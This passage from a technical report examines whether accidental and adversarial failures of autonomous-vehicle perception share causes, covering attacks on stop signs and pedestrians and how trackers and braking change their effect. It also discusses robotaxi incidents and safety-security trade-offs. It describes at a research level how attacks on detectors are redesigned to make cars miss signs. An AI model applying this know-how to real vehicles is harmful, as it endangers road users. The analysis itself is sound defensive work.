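can alter the result. With p = 99 per cent, q = 1 per cent and s = 0.1, R is again 0.23. That is little protection for the price, since the network has to process many copies of every camera frame.

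### Patterns that predict well but break easily

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes attacks to the patterns a network learns. It calls a pattern in an image useful if it correlates with the correct label. A useful pattern is robust if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has made the worst permitted change, and non-robust otherwise. For example, a faint texture might predict "lorry" in nearly every photograph, yet a tiny change could reverse it. Ordinary training rewards the network for using any useful pattern, whether or not it is robust.

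To test this, the researchers changed each training image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to another class, then relabeled it as that class. The new labels looked wrong to people. The researchers trained new networks on these images alone and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
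| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed images, each class always relabelled as the same other class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10 per cent accuracy. The invisible changes therefore carried information about the classes, and a network's reliance on them can't be merely an accident of its training.

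This account allows for a shared cause, because rain could also destroy a fragile texture. But it suggests that the two failures may differ in kind, since rain removes evidence for the right answer, while an attacker can turn the same pattern into evidence for a wrong one. It also suggests that collecting more ordinary photographs will not help against attacks, because the fragile pattern gives the right answer on them.

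Ilyas and colleagues accept that attacks can have causes other than fragile patterns. Later work disputes how much these patterns explain. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many fragile patterns are small parts of features people also use, such as a cat's whiskers, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns are useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use fragile patterns from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one set of trained weights.

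Whether a weakness comes from patterns in the training images or from a bug in one network affects how to repair it. Ilyas and colleagues argue that different networks learn the same fragile patterns, which is why an attack on one often works on another. A weakness of this kind would probably return after every retraining on similar images. Retraining might remove a bug, but the new weights could have a different one, which security testers would miss if they only repeated last year's attacks.

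### Why training against attacks made fog worse

If accidental and adversarial failures had a single cause, adversarial training should help in bad weather. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) reports tests of several training methods on CIFAR-10 images with simulated disturbances. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five severity levels for each disturbance. AutoAugment trains the network on a varied mixture of transformed images.

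| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 96 | 87 | 97 |
| Shot noise (grain) | 68 | 83 | 78 |
| Glass blur | 57 | 80 | 76 |
| Snow | 85 | 83 | 89 |
| Contrast change | 82 | 77 | 95 |
| Fog | 90 | 73 | 95 |

Adversarial training greatly reduced errors on images with noise or blur, but it raised the error rate in fog from 10 to 27 per cent. Ford and colleagues had seen the same effect. At the most severe contrast change, adversarial training lowered their network's accuracy from 85.7 to 55.3 per cent.

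Yin and colleagues explain this in terms of spatial frequency. Fine detail that changes from pixel to pixel has a high frequency, and broad shading has a low one. Grain mostly affects fine detail, while fog and contrast changes mostly affect broad shading. Adversarial training makes the network rely less on fine detail and more on broad shading, so the network handles damage to fine detail better and damage to broad shading worse.

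The researchers themselves showed that this explanation is incomplete. They trained a network on random noise with the same frequencies as fog, which should have prepared it for fog, but its accuracy in the most severe fog fell from 74 to 46 per cent. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore fine detail but not broad shading, because broad shading carries most of the information in natural images.

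AutoAugment improved accuracy in most conditions without reducing it on undisturbed images, so a developer can repair many accidental failures without adversarial training. The table doesn't show whether AutoAugment also stops attacks. Researchers have claimed that some other methods do both. For example, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019) added noise inside the network during training and reported gains against attacks and corruptions on small images (*Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation*).

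These results are evidence against a single cause for all failures. They are compatible with a partly shared cause that links attacks to grain and blur but not to fog. That would be a problem for road vehicles, which encounter fog more often than severe grain.

### Patches and lights are not small changes

All of these experiments used small changes spread over the image, but an attacker beside the road usually changes a small part of the scene completely. A patch that covers 1 per cent of a 224 by 224 image changes about 500 pixels, or 1,500 colour values. If each value changes by 0.5, the length of the change is 0.5 · √1,500 ≈ 19, more than 80 times the 0.23 in Ford and colleagues' formula.

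If the boundary were flat everywhere and the network equally sensitive to every value, the patch would move the image about 1.9 towards the boundary, eight times as far as necessary. Under the half-space model, patches should therefore work easily. This prediction is weak because Ford and colleagues searched for errors only up to a distance of 1, so their measurements don't show whether the boundary stays flat out to 19.

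The natural counterpart of a patch is an ordinary poster, a leaf on the lens or a reflection. None of these resembles Gaussian noise, so a study of patches would have to compare them with such objects instead. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) goes part of the way by testing patches alone and together with natural corruptions. These tests show whether bad weather helps the attacker, but not whether the patch and the weather cause failures through the same weakness.

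Software can often tell an attack from noise. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a method for flagging attacks without mistaking natural disturbances for them, and reports that the method remained 96 per cent accurate on small images with Gaussian noise. But being able to tell the inputs apart doesn't show that the failures have different causes, because two very different inputs can push a network across the same decision boundary.

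### What newer detectors show

Detectors have changed a good deal since 2019, but disturbances still reduce their accuracy. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) tested the detector RT-DETR and recent versions of YOLO on corrupted images. All lost accuracy steadily as the corruption became more severe.

The largest direct comparison, *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), measured the accuracy of 61 object detectors, each under the most damaging attack tested and the most damaging of more than 20 simulated natural disturbances. It found no correlation between accuracy under attack and accuracy under disturbance. If one weakness caused most failures, detectors that resist attacks should also resist natural disturbances. Accuracy on ordinary images did correlate strongly with accuracy under natural disturbances.

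They warn against reading much into the lack of correlation. Their measure keeps only each detector's score under the worst disturbance, and nearly all detectors failed completely in some kinds of simulated motion blur and fog. Almost every score is therefore close to zero, and small differences between them are weak evidence of how the detectors really rank. The researchers also lacked the computing power to attack the two detectors that performed best under natural disturbances. For 76 networks that label every pixel, they found a positive but not strong correlation, and only for one of the two types of attack.

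Even a clean result would not show whether accidental and adversarial failures have the same cause, because it would compare different detectors. A weakness that all 61 detectors share equally could cause both kinds of failure in each of them without producing any correlation across them.

### Vision-language models and the cost in ordinary accuracy

Many vision-language models use the image encoder from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and their captions, to convert pictures into numbers that the rest of the model can use. Developers can retrain CLIP on attacked images to make a "robust" version. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 models, including six of these robust versions, on images that are hard even though no one has calculated pixel changes to fool a model. One set, ImageNet-A, contains 7,500 unaltered photographs that people mostly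 recognise but an older type of classifier got wrong. Another shows objects with misleading labels physically attached to them.

Robust CLIP did worse than standard CLIP in most of these tests, with 34 per cent accuracy on ImageNet-A and 32 per cent on the mislabelled objects. The second result matters for cars whose driving model reads text in the scene, because attaching a wrong label takes no technical skill, and training against computed attacks made the encoder more vulnerable to it. SigLIP2, a newer family of encoders, did best overall, which Jia and colleagues think may be due to more varied training data. Their tests don't include the computed attacks that robust CLIP was trained to resist, so they can't show which encoder is safer on balance.

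Adversarial training also still lowers accuracy on ordinary images. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports captioning scores for LLaVA, a model that describes images and answers questions about them. On ordinary images, LLaVA scored 100.3 with one encoder and 87.6 with a more robust one. Under an attack that changed each colour value by at most four brightness steps, it scored 9.6 with the first encoder and 55.0 with the second. A developer would accept the lower score on ordinary images if they expected attacks, but not if they expected only ordinary images.

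Adversarial training gives modest protection. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports an improved method with which a version of CLIP averages 56 per cent accuracy over 14 data sets. Accuracy falls to about 34 per cent when an attacker may change each pixel value by one brightness step. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) describes the loss of ordinary accuracy as inherent in this kind of training and proposes a method that reduces it. For patch attacks, *IPG* (2025) limits this loss of accuracy in a detector by keeping half of the training images free of attacks.

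There is a theoretical reason to expect the loss. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) distinguishes resistance to every permitted change from resistance to all but a small share of them. Complete resistance can require far more training data and lower ordinary accuracy. In some classes of problem, the weaker kind requires almost no extra data and barely lowers accuracy. Safety engineers mostly need the weaker kind, since accidents happen by chance, but security engineers need nearly complete resistance.

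*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) cites earlier work in which training on random disturbances made networks robust to those disturbances but left them with almost no resistance to attacks. This is unsurprising given Ford and colleagues' formula. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 image by one brightness step moves the image a distance of about 1.5. If all of that movement were towards the decision boundary, a network could resist the attack only if its error rate in noise of strength 0.1 were below one in 10⁵⁰. Training on random noise will not achieve that, so even if both kinds of failure come from the same boundary, a repair for one may not fix the other.

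### An experiment for deployed perception

Evidence is missing on whether a repair aimed at one kind of failure also reduces the other in a real detector. *RESBev* (2026), a study of perception for driving, comes close to providing it. The study trained a system on two attacks and on fog, brightness changes and lost frames, then tested it on these and on five disturbances not used in training, including another attack, snow and darkness. Because the training combined attacks and natural disturbances, the results don't show which kind of training produced which gain.

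A manufacturer could separate the two by retraining several versions of its production detector from the same starting point. Each version would get the same number of additional images, and engineers would test them all in staged scenes with the car's own camera.

| Additional training images | Result if the cause is shared | Result if the causes are separate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural conditions, such as rain, glare and police lights | Fewer accidental misses and fewer misses under attack | Fewer accidental misses only |
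| Attacks, such as patches and chosen light patterns | Fewer of both | Fewer misses under attack only |
| Ordinary scenes in good weather | Little change in either | Little change in either |

The last version is a control, because any extra training might improve the detector a little. As the fog experiments showed, a fourth result is possible in every row, where repairing one kind of failure makes the other worse. The engineers should also measure each version's accuracy on ordinary scenes.

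The test needs three precautions to be informative. The rain, patches and lights in the test must differ from those in the training, or the engineers would learn only that the detector remembers them. Testers must search for new attacks on each version of the detector, since a patch designed for the old network may fail against the new one for trivial reasons. The engineers should also repeat the training several times, because a blind spot specific to one set of weights would otherwise look like an effect of the training images.

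Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had appeared to work only because they made the search for errors fail, and none of them improved accuracy in noise. If a version resists attacks but is no more accurate in any natural condition, the engineers should suspect that the search for errors failed before they conclude that the causes are separate.

The test could be fairly small. If one version misses 40 per cent of obstacles in a given condition and another misses 20 per cent, about 80 independent approaches per version would detect the difference four times in five, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Detecting a smaller difference would take many more approaches.

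Accidental and adversarial failures may well share a cause for some triggers but not for others. Training on police lights should help against an attacker's lamps, at least for similar patterns, but the evidence so far gives little reason to expect that better performance in rain would make an adversarial patch less effective. Until someone tests this, analysts can list an insufficiency such as poor robustness once in a joint assessment, but they should record test results and repairs separately for each trigger.

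## How often a perception error becomes a dangerous vehicle movement

Whatever the cause, a missed object endangers people only if the car then moves wrongly or fails to react. A car does not decide from a single image, and it can lose an object for several frames without changing speed. Most experiments, however, test only the detector's output. For *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) started from a search that returned 9,748 papers. After filtering the results, following references and reading the candidates, they kept 21 that tested whether an attack made the whole vehicle fail.

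### Five attacks and no missed stop

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, examined whether attacks that fool an object detector also defeat the whole driving system. They selected five published attacks, each a printed pattern that makes a detector overlook a stop sign, and tried them on Faster R-CNN and three versions of YOLO. They filmed the signs from the road at distances of 4 to 45 metres and measured how often each detector found the sign at each distance. In a simulator, they then drove a car with a tracker, a planner and brake control towards a stop sign at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, deleting detections to match the measured rates.

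The attacks hid the sign in 5.2 to 71.2 per cent of frames, but the car never crossed the stop line. Each setting had only ten runs, so the true violation rate in each could still be as high as 26 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

The 71.2 per cent figure also makes the attack look more effective than it was. It is an average over nine stretches of road out to 45 metres, and beyond 20 metres YOLO v2 did not find even an unaltered sign. By the same average, the detector missed the unaltered sign about 66 per cent of the time, so the highest-scoring attack added only about five percentage points. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the attacked sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

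### Seven frames before the last chance to brake

A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 30 miles per hour, or 13.4 metres per second, and a hard braking rate of 6 metres per second squared, this is

13.4² / 12 ≈ 15 metres

A detection inside the last 15 metres comes too late for the car to stop at the line. The car covers the stretch from 20 to 15 metres in 0.37 seconds, during which a camera recording 20 frames per second sees the sign about seven times. One of the attacks on YOLO v3 still left the detector finding the sign in 90.4 per cent of frames there. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all seven is

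0.096⁷ ≈ 1 in 13 million

The real margin is smaller, because a tracker accepts an object only after several detections in a row. Among open-source driving systems, Baidu's Apollo requires four and Autoware three, according to Wang and colleagues. With seven independent frames, the chance of a long enough run is 86 per cent under Apollo's rule and 97 per cent under Autoware's. Adding the seven frames between 25 and 20 metres, where the detector found the sign only 38 per cent of the time, raises the Apollo figure to about 90 per cent.

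In the other 10 per cent of approaches, the car confirms the sign slightly late. The detector found the attacked sign in every frame between 15 and 10 metres, so four more frames would be enough. The car covers less than 3 metres in that time and would stop a little past the line. Wang and colleagues would count this as a violation, although it is far less dangerous than crossing the junction at full speed.

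The braking rate matters at least as much as the tracker. At 35 miles per hour, a car needs about 20 metres to stop at the hard rate but 36 metres at a gentler 3.4 metres per second squared, so with gentle braking the software has to confirm the sign while it is still much smaller in the image. Wang and colleagues repeated one of the original attacks at this speed with three tracker settings. The car ran the sign in 20 to 50 per cent of trials with gentle braking and in none with hard braking. A manufacturer that limited braking for passengers' comfort could turn a harmless detector error into a missed stop, unless the planner could still brake harder when the software confirmed a sign late.

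### What changed when the attack took the whole car into account

Wang and colleagues then redesigned three of the attacks to account for the car's braking distance and tracker. The table compares the original and redesigned attacks. The middle column counts only the distances at which a detection still affects whether the car can stop.

| Detector | Frames missed at all distances | Frames missed where it matters for stopping | Runs past the stop line |
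|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 71% → 88% | 33% → 85% | 0% → 100% at 25 mph |
| YOLO v3 | 53% → 70% | 34% → 66% | 0% → 40% at 25 mph, 0% → 100% at 30 mph |
| YOLO v5 | 41% → 62% | 27% → 57% | 0% → 10% at 25 mph, 0% → 80% at 30 mph, 0% → 100% at 35 mph |

Violations rose on average from none to about 70 per cent of runs, while the share of missed frames rose by only 17 to 21 percentage points. An attack that hides the sign in 62 per cent of frames can therefore be much more dangerous than one that hides it in 71 per cent. At 25 miles per hour, the redesigned attack on YOLO v5 failed in every run. After the researchers changed it again, it worked in one run out of ten. Slow cars are hard to attack because they need less distance to stop, so they can still stop in time if the detector recognises the sign only at close range.

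The researchers included only settings in which the car always stopped at an unaltered sign, which left one speed for YOLO v2 and two for YOLO v3. The omissions are hard to reconcile with the first results, which list no violations at an unaltered sign at any speed. If the car ran unaltered signs in the omitted settings, those detectors were inadequate at those speeds even without an attacker, which would be a SOTIF problem.

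The finding that older attacks have no effect on the car does not extend to pedestrians either. In the same simulator, a published pattern printed on a T-shirt led to collisions in 47 per cent of runs on average, and a redesigned version raised this to 82 per cent. With YOLO v5, the original pattern led to collisions in 0 per cent of runs at 25 miles per hour, 10 per cent at 30 and 60 per cent at 35. YOLO v2 was easier to fool. Between 15 and 20 metres, the original pattern hid the person from it in 86 per cent of frames, compared with 37 per cent for YOLO v5, and the car hit the pedestrian in every run at 30 and 35 miles per hour.

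### When misses come in runs

These simulations deleted each detection at random, so a miss in one frame did not make a miss in the next more likely. The seven-frame calculation rests on the same assumption. On a real road, misses tend to occur in consecutive frames, because whatever hid the sign in one frame is usually still there 50 milliseconds later.

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, model missed detections as a Markov chain, in which the chance of a miss depends on whether the detector is currently missing the object. In a simplified version that works frame by frame, let m be the average miss rate and c the chance that a missed frame follows another missed frame. The probability of missing seven frames in a row is then m · c⁶. With m at 9.6 per cent, as in the stop-sign example, the results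 are:

| Chance that one miss follows another | Average run of misses | Chance of missing all seven frames |
|---|---|---|
| 9.6% (independent) | 1.1 frames | 1 in 13 million |
| 50% | 2 frames | 1 in 670 |
| 90% | 10 frames | 1 in 20 |
| 100% | The whole approach | 1 in 10 |

The detector misses the same share of frames in every row, so a test report that gives only this share does not show whether the car almost never overlooks the sign or overlooks it on one approach in ten. When misses are independent, the car typically fails by confirming the sign a few frames late, but when they are correlated and come in long runs, it may reach the braking point without having seen the sign at all.

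Flashing emergency lights cause misses of this kind. If each low spell in the PaniCar recordings lasted about 0.15 seconds, it would cover three consecutive frames at 20 frames per second. Three misses in the middle of the seven frames would leave no four detections in a row, so a tracker with Apollo's rule would not confirm the vehicle in that stretch, even though it was detected in the other four frames. The tracker would probably confirm it a moment later, between two low spells. Whether that is soon enough depends on the timing of the flashes and the speed of the car, and an average miss rate includes neither.

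Engineers can design the car's controller for such interruptions. Yan and colleagues give a condition under which a driving controller's average squared error stays within a limit, even when several detections in a row are missed and the remaining measurements are noisy. They apply it to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. A rare long run of misses could still end in a collision despite the limit on average error, so engineers would still need to know how long the runs are.

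### Tests on production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether attacks that hide signs work on commercial cars. They used four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from best-selling brands in the United States, and did not name the models. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs and one recognised both. They reproduced three published attacks, designed each on two publicly available detectors, and drove every car past the resulting signs three times at 5 miles per hour, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons.

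Only two of the 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign ever worked. Both succeeded in all three runs, against the stop-sign function of the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent when the original papers tested the attacks on detectors they were not designed for. An attack counted as successful if the dashboard did not show the sign when the driver needed it. The test therefore measured a warning to the driver, not the car's braking.

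One possible reason for the low rate is that cars can keep a sign in memory after it disappears from view. The researchers showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had stood. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed that place, whereas an ordinary tracker drops an object within about three seconds.

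Memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Suppose a car approaches in m stretches, each long enough for it to memorise a sign, and the attack succeeds in stretch i with probability fᵢ. Then

- the chance of hiding the sign throughout is f₁ · f₂ · … · fₘ
- the chance of making a false sign stick is 1 − (1 − f₁) · (1 − f₂) · … · (1 − fₘ)

If an attack has a 50 per cent chance of working in each of five stretches, hiding a sign succeeds 3 per cent of the time and faking one succeeds 97 per cent of the time. When the researchers applied the first formula to the three hiding attacks, using measurements on the detectors each attack was originally designed for, the success rates fell from 57 to 7 per cent, from 87 to 45 per cent and from 48 to 5 per cent. The same asymmetry applies to accidental errors. One good view of a sign can make up for glare in all the others, but one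 misread advertisement may leave a false speed limit on the display.

Memory does not explain the differences between the four cars. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, while the car that two attacks fooled had memory. The low speed of the test probably also helped the cars, because a slower car has far more chances to recognise the sign once and remember it. At 5 miles per hour, a car takes 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign, and at 30 it takes less than four. The formulas also multiply probabilities, which assumes that the stretches are independent. If one pattern either fools the detector all the way or not at all, the chance of hiding the sign in the example is close to 50 per cent instead of 3.

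### Errors that grow inside the driving software

A tracker or a memory can absorb an error, but later stages can also make one worse. In *Cybersecurity Testing and Attack Propagation Analysis of Autonomous Driving Software*, Roberts (2025) traced errors through the software of iseAuto, a slow driverless shuttle, mostly in simulation. In one experiment, false lidar points made the shuttle detect a nonexistent obstacle while it was overtaking another vehicle. The planner rejected the paths on the obstacle's side and steered back towards the vehicle it was passing. In the scenario that the shuttle otherwise handled best, collisions rose from 4 per cent of runs to an average of 34.2 per cent across nine versions of the attack, which ranged from 4 to 54 per cent.

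The result was less clear in a scenario where the shuttle drove badly even without an attack. It collided in 18 per cent of runs without an attack and in an average of 14.7 per cent with one. But that average includes three versions with zeros in every category, including successful overtaking, which suggests missing data. Without them, the average is 22 per cent. There were too few tests with the real shuttle to add much. It came within 0.42 metres of a parked car in one of two runs without an attack, and within 0.38 and 0.32 metres in two of three runs with one.

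In a second experiment, Roberts left perception out and gave the planner a false sideways position for the shuttle during overtaking. The experiment had 300 runs without a position error and 100 for each size of error.

| Error in sideways position | Collision | Emergency stop in the passing lane | Overtaking completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 19% | 52% |
| Smallest, about 20 to 25 cm | 24% | 34% | 24% |
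| Middle | 5% | 81% | 2% |
| Largest, about 1 m | 13% | 74% | 0% |

The smallest error caused the most collisions, so ranking the errors by size would have put them in the wrong order. A larger error usually made the shuttle stop in the wrong lane before hitting the other vehicle, although stopping there is also dangerous if traffic is coming.

The effect of an error also depends on the manoeuvre. Roberts added noise to the steering sensor, whose readings the shuttle also uses to estimate its position. The faintest noise caused no safety violations on a straight road, but it raised the share of overtaking runs with violations from 1 to 18 per cent. With the strongest noise, the shuttle lost its position in 28 per cent of overtaking runs and drove onto the pavement in 23 per cent. None of these experiments started from a camera network's error, and the shuttle's software found lidar obstacles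 by grouping nearby points. They are evidence about the stages after perception, which would also receive a neural network's errors.

### What crashes add to the experiments

On 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019), the sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a marked crossing. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path.

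The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, but it delayed braking for one second because Uber had designed it to avoid reacting to false alarms. At a little over 40 miles per hour, a car braking at 6 metres per second squared needs about 30 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 1.6 seconds without braking. Immediate braking would therefore not have stopped the car in time, but it would have roughly halved its speed at the impact. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone.

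The perception system in the Tempe crash detected Herzberg in plenty of time, so a test that counted only missed objects might have given it a good score. But the system kept changing her label, and the software's rule for changed labels turned that error into a failure to brake. Zhang and colleagues deliberately caused the first part of this sequence in recorded data by changing a car's label, which made the tracker drop its history.

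The best-documented recent case is NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving system, which lost track of vehicles ahead in poor visibility. The agency opened the inquiry in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. In a less serious case, Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 robotaxis in May 2025 and reported to NHTSA that its cars had hit gates, chains and similar barriers 16 times between 2022 and late 2024, without injuring anyone.

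These cases, like the crashes of Tesla cars into emergency vehicles, show that perception failures can cause collisions, but not how often. Investigators see only the failures that led to a crash or a complaint, and not, for example, the times a robotaxi detected a gate late but still avoided it. In simulations, researchers know how many errors they caused but have to assume how the car and its surroundings behave.

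### Whether anyone has attacked perception in traffic

No regulator or manufacturer appears to have publicly confirmed an attack that made a car's camera-based neural network fail in ordinary traffic. The closest documented event involved satellite navigation, not a neural network. Roberts reports that false GPS signals near the port of a capital city made a driverless ride-hailing vehicle lose track of its position. The signals also disturbed other equipment, so the vehicle was probably not the target.

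In 2023, activists in San Francisco used a simpler method to immobilise robotaxis, placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The cars had probably not misread anything, so the activists exploited a cautious rule instead of a weakness in the network.

The lack of confirmed attacks is weak evidence that they are rare. A detector's log does not record why a lamp was flashing, and an investigator who finds glare or a damaged sign has little reason to suspect an attack. Criminals who want to harm someone with a car also have easier methods, though this may change as more cars drive themselves.

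### Ratings based on the detector alone

A detector's miss rate does not enter the ratings in a HARA, but the experiments are relevant to how engineers describe the malfunction. "Misses a stop sign" covers both a single lost frame at 40 metres, which has no effect on the car, and a sign that the tracker has not confirmed by the braking point. A more useful description includes speed and distance, such as "at 30 miles per hour, the car has not confirmed the sign 15 metres before the line". Engineers can turn this into a requirement for the detector and tracker. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues cite Salay and others, who found that this link between a system's safety requirements and the guaranteed performance of its components is missing, particularly for perception.

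Published success rates can mislead a TARA analyst in both directions. An attack that hides a sign in 71 per cent of frames may seem highly feasible, although it never made the simulated car miss a stop. The zero violations may lead the analyst to dismiss the threat, although the same researchers raised the violation rate to about 70 per cent with a better attack. Feasibility should describe the effort needed to make the car do something dangerous, including the work of finding out how it brakes and tracks objects. When Pavlitska and colleagues rated a sticker that makes a vehicle look like empty road, they treated the network's error as leading directly to a crash. The pedestrian results make that step plausible for some objects, but the stop-sign results show that it can fail for others.

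An attack feasibility rating that relies on the tracker, memory and brakes for protection is valid only for the configuration tested. If a software update makes braking gentler or the tracker slower to accept objects, analysts have to rate the attack again, even if the detector is unchanged. They should also require more evidence before giving a low rating. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an attack succeeds in fewer than 1 per cent of approaches, testers need about 300 runs without a violation, and the misses in those runs have to follow the same pattern over time as they do on the road.

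## Whether protection against accidents weakens protection against attacks

A car that remembers road signs copes better with glare and with an attacker who hides a sign, but it also holds on to a false sign. Other safeguards that work while the car is driving can also both help and harm. Kolb and colleagues call a safeguard reinforcing if it reduces both accidents and attacks, and antagonistic if it reduces one at the expense of the other. Whether a safeguard is reinforcing or antagonistic often depends on what the car does once the safeguard reacts.

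### Lowering the detection threshold

The simplest way to protect a detector against flashing emergency lights is to lower its detection threshold. Feldman and colleagues ran three detectors on videos of real emergency vehicles before any retraining. The table shows the share of car detections whose confidence exceeded each threshold.

| Detector | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
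| Faster R-CNN | 71% | 59% | 44% | 28% |
| YOLO | 51% | 42% | 33% | 24% |
| SSD | 47% | 39% | 31% | 23% |

With Faster R-CNN, a car would keep two and a half times as many detections at a threshold of 0.5 as at 0.8. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that a lower threshold also admits more false objects, but none of their metrics counts these. An engineer therefore cannot tell from the study how many shadows and posters a car would mistake for obstacles at a threshold of 0.3.

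A lower detection threshold also makes it harder for an attacker to hide a car with lights, but easier to fake an obstacle. If a projected figure scores 0.4, the car ignores it at a threshold of 0.5 but may brake at 0.3. Accidental false objects appear at random, but an attacker can project the figure just after a bend, where the drivers behind have little time to react.

Engineers could reduce the conflict with two thresholds, a high one for new objects and a low one for objects the software is already tracking. The score of a car behind flashing lights recovers between flashes, so the software could start tracking the car at a high score and continue through the dips. The projected figure would never pass the high threshold. However, the software would track a false object for longer if it passed that threshold once. The three trackers that Feldman and colleagues tried did not make up for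 lost detections, so this rule would need its own test.

Their proposed remedy, a framework called Caracetamol, has a similar weakness. It runs the original detector on the unaltered image and a retrained copy on an image without flare, then merges the results so that no original detection disappears. If the merger also keeps everything the copy detects, an attacker can fake an object by fooling either network. Feldman and colleagues discuss attacks on the framework only briefly, arguing that nobody can apply adversarial changes to emergency lights. That does not rule out a patch on the parked vehicle. They did prepare for one kind of attack, in which someone sets up a siren away from any vehicle, by placing the artificial lights at random positions in the training images, such as in a tree or on the ground.

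### Stopping when in doubt

A driverless car can stop when its perception system has low confidence, which limits the harm from a perception error. But anyone who can lower that confidence can immobilize the car. Kolb and colleagues mention a similar trick in buildings, where intruders set off a fire alarm to release a lock.

In 2023, an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel immobilised Waymo and Cruise robotaxis in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The group did this dozens of times within a few months. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* reports that a coned car flashed its lights and stood still until someone removed the cone, while KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* reports that a technician had to reset it. The activists told Mission Local that company teams could arrive within ten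 minutes. In a video that Fortune (2023) describes, the group complained that robotaxis block buses, emergency vehicles and everyday traffic, so its protest exploited the behaviour it objected to.

Robotaxis also stop in the wrong place when nobody is interfering with them. San Francisco's police and fire departments counted 55 incidents in six months in which driverless cars got in the way of rescue operations. The Independent's *Lyft and Uber drivers protest Waymo robotaxis as California considers further regulations* reports that stalled Waymos blocked streets during a power cut in December 2025 and that the company paused its service. Overcautious stops are therefore a safety problem too, and reducing needless stops would help against both accidents and protesters.

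But making the cars less cautious around cones would be risky. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June 2026 because their software had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. One passenger said his car "went through the cones and then sped up", according to ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways after three of them entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

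That same autumn, a man in Denver was throwing eggs at Waymos and trapping them with traffic cones, which the cars treat as no-go zones (Tangermann, 2026, *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*). The company recorded about 30 incidents, according to Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos*, and prosecutors brought no charges because they saw no damage.

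The locked door meets the strict definition of antagonism, and this case comes close. Anyone with a cone can trap a car that obeys every cone, but a car that ignores cones endangers road workers. Engineers can avoid this trade-off only by giving the car more information. For example, a cone on the bonnet cannot mark a construction zone, and a ring of cones on an ordinary street, with no signs or workers, could prompt the car to ask a remote operator for permission to leave.

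A quick release also matters to the people inside. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that vandalism in San Francisco left a robotaxi passenger helpless. Hazard analysts may regard a stationary car as safe, but it offers passengers little protection from someone attacking it.

### Which sensor to believe

Sensor fusion improves both safety and security if the car overlooks an obstacle only when every sensor misses it. But the same rule puts safety and security in conflict over false obstacles, because deceiving one sensor is enough to make the car brake.

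In this invented example, the camera and lidar each miss 1 obstacle in 100 and each report a false obstacle on 1 empty stretch of road in 1,000, and their errors are independent. The third row adds a radar with the same error rates. In the two attack columns, the attacker completely controls what the camera path reports.

| The car accepts an obstacle if | Miss by chance | Miss when an attacker hides it from the camera | False obstacle by chance | False obstacle when an attacker shows it to the camera |
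|---|---|---|---|---|
| either of two sensors reports it | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 2 in 1,000 | always |
| both sensors report it | 2 in 100 | always | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
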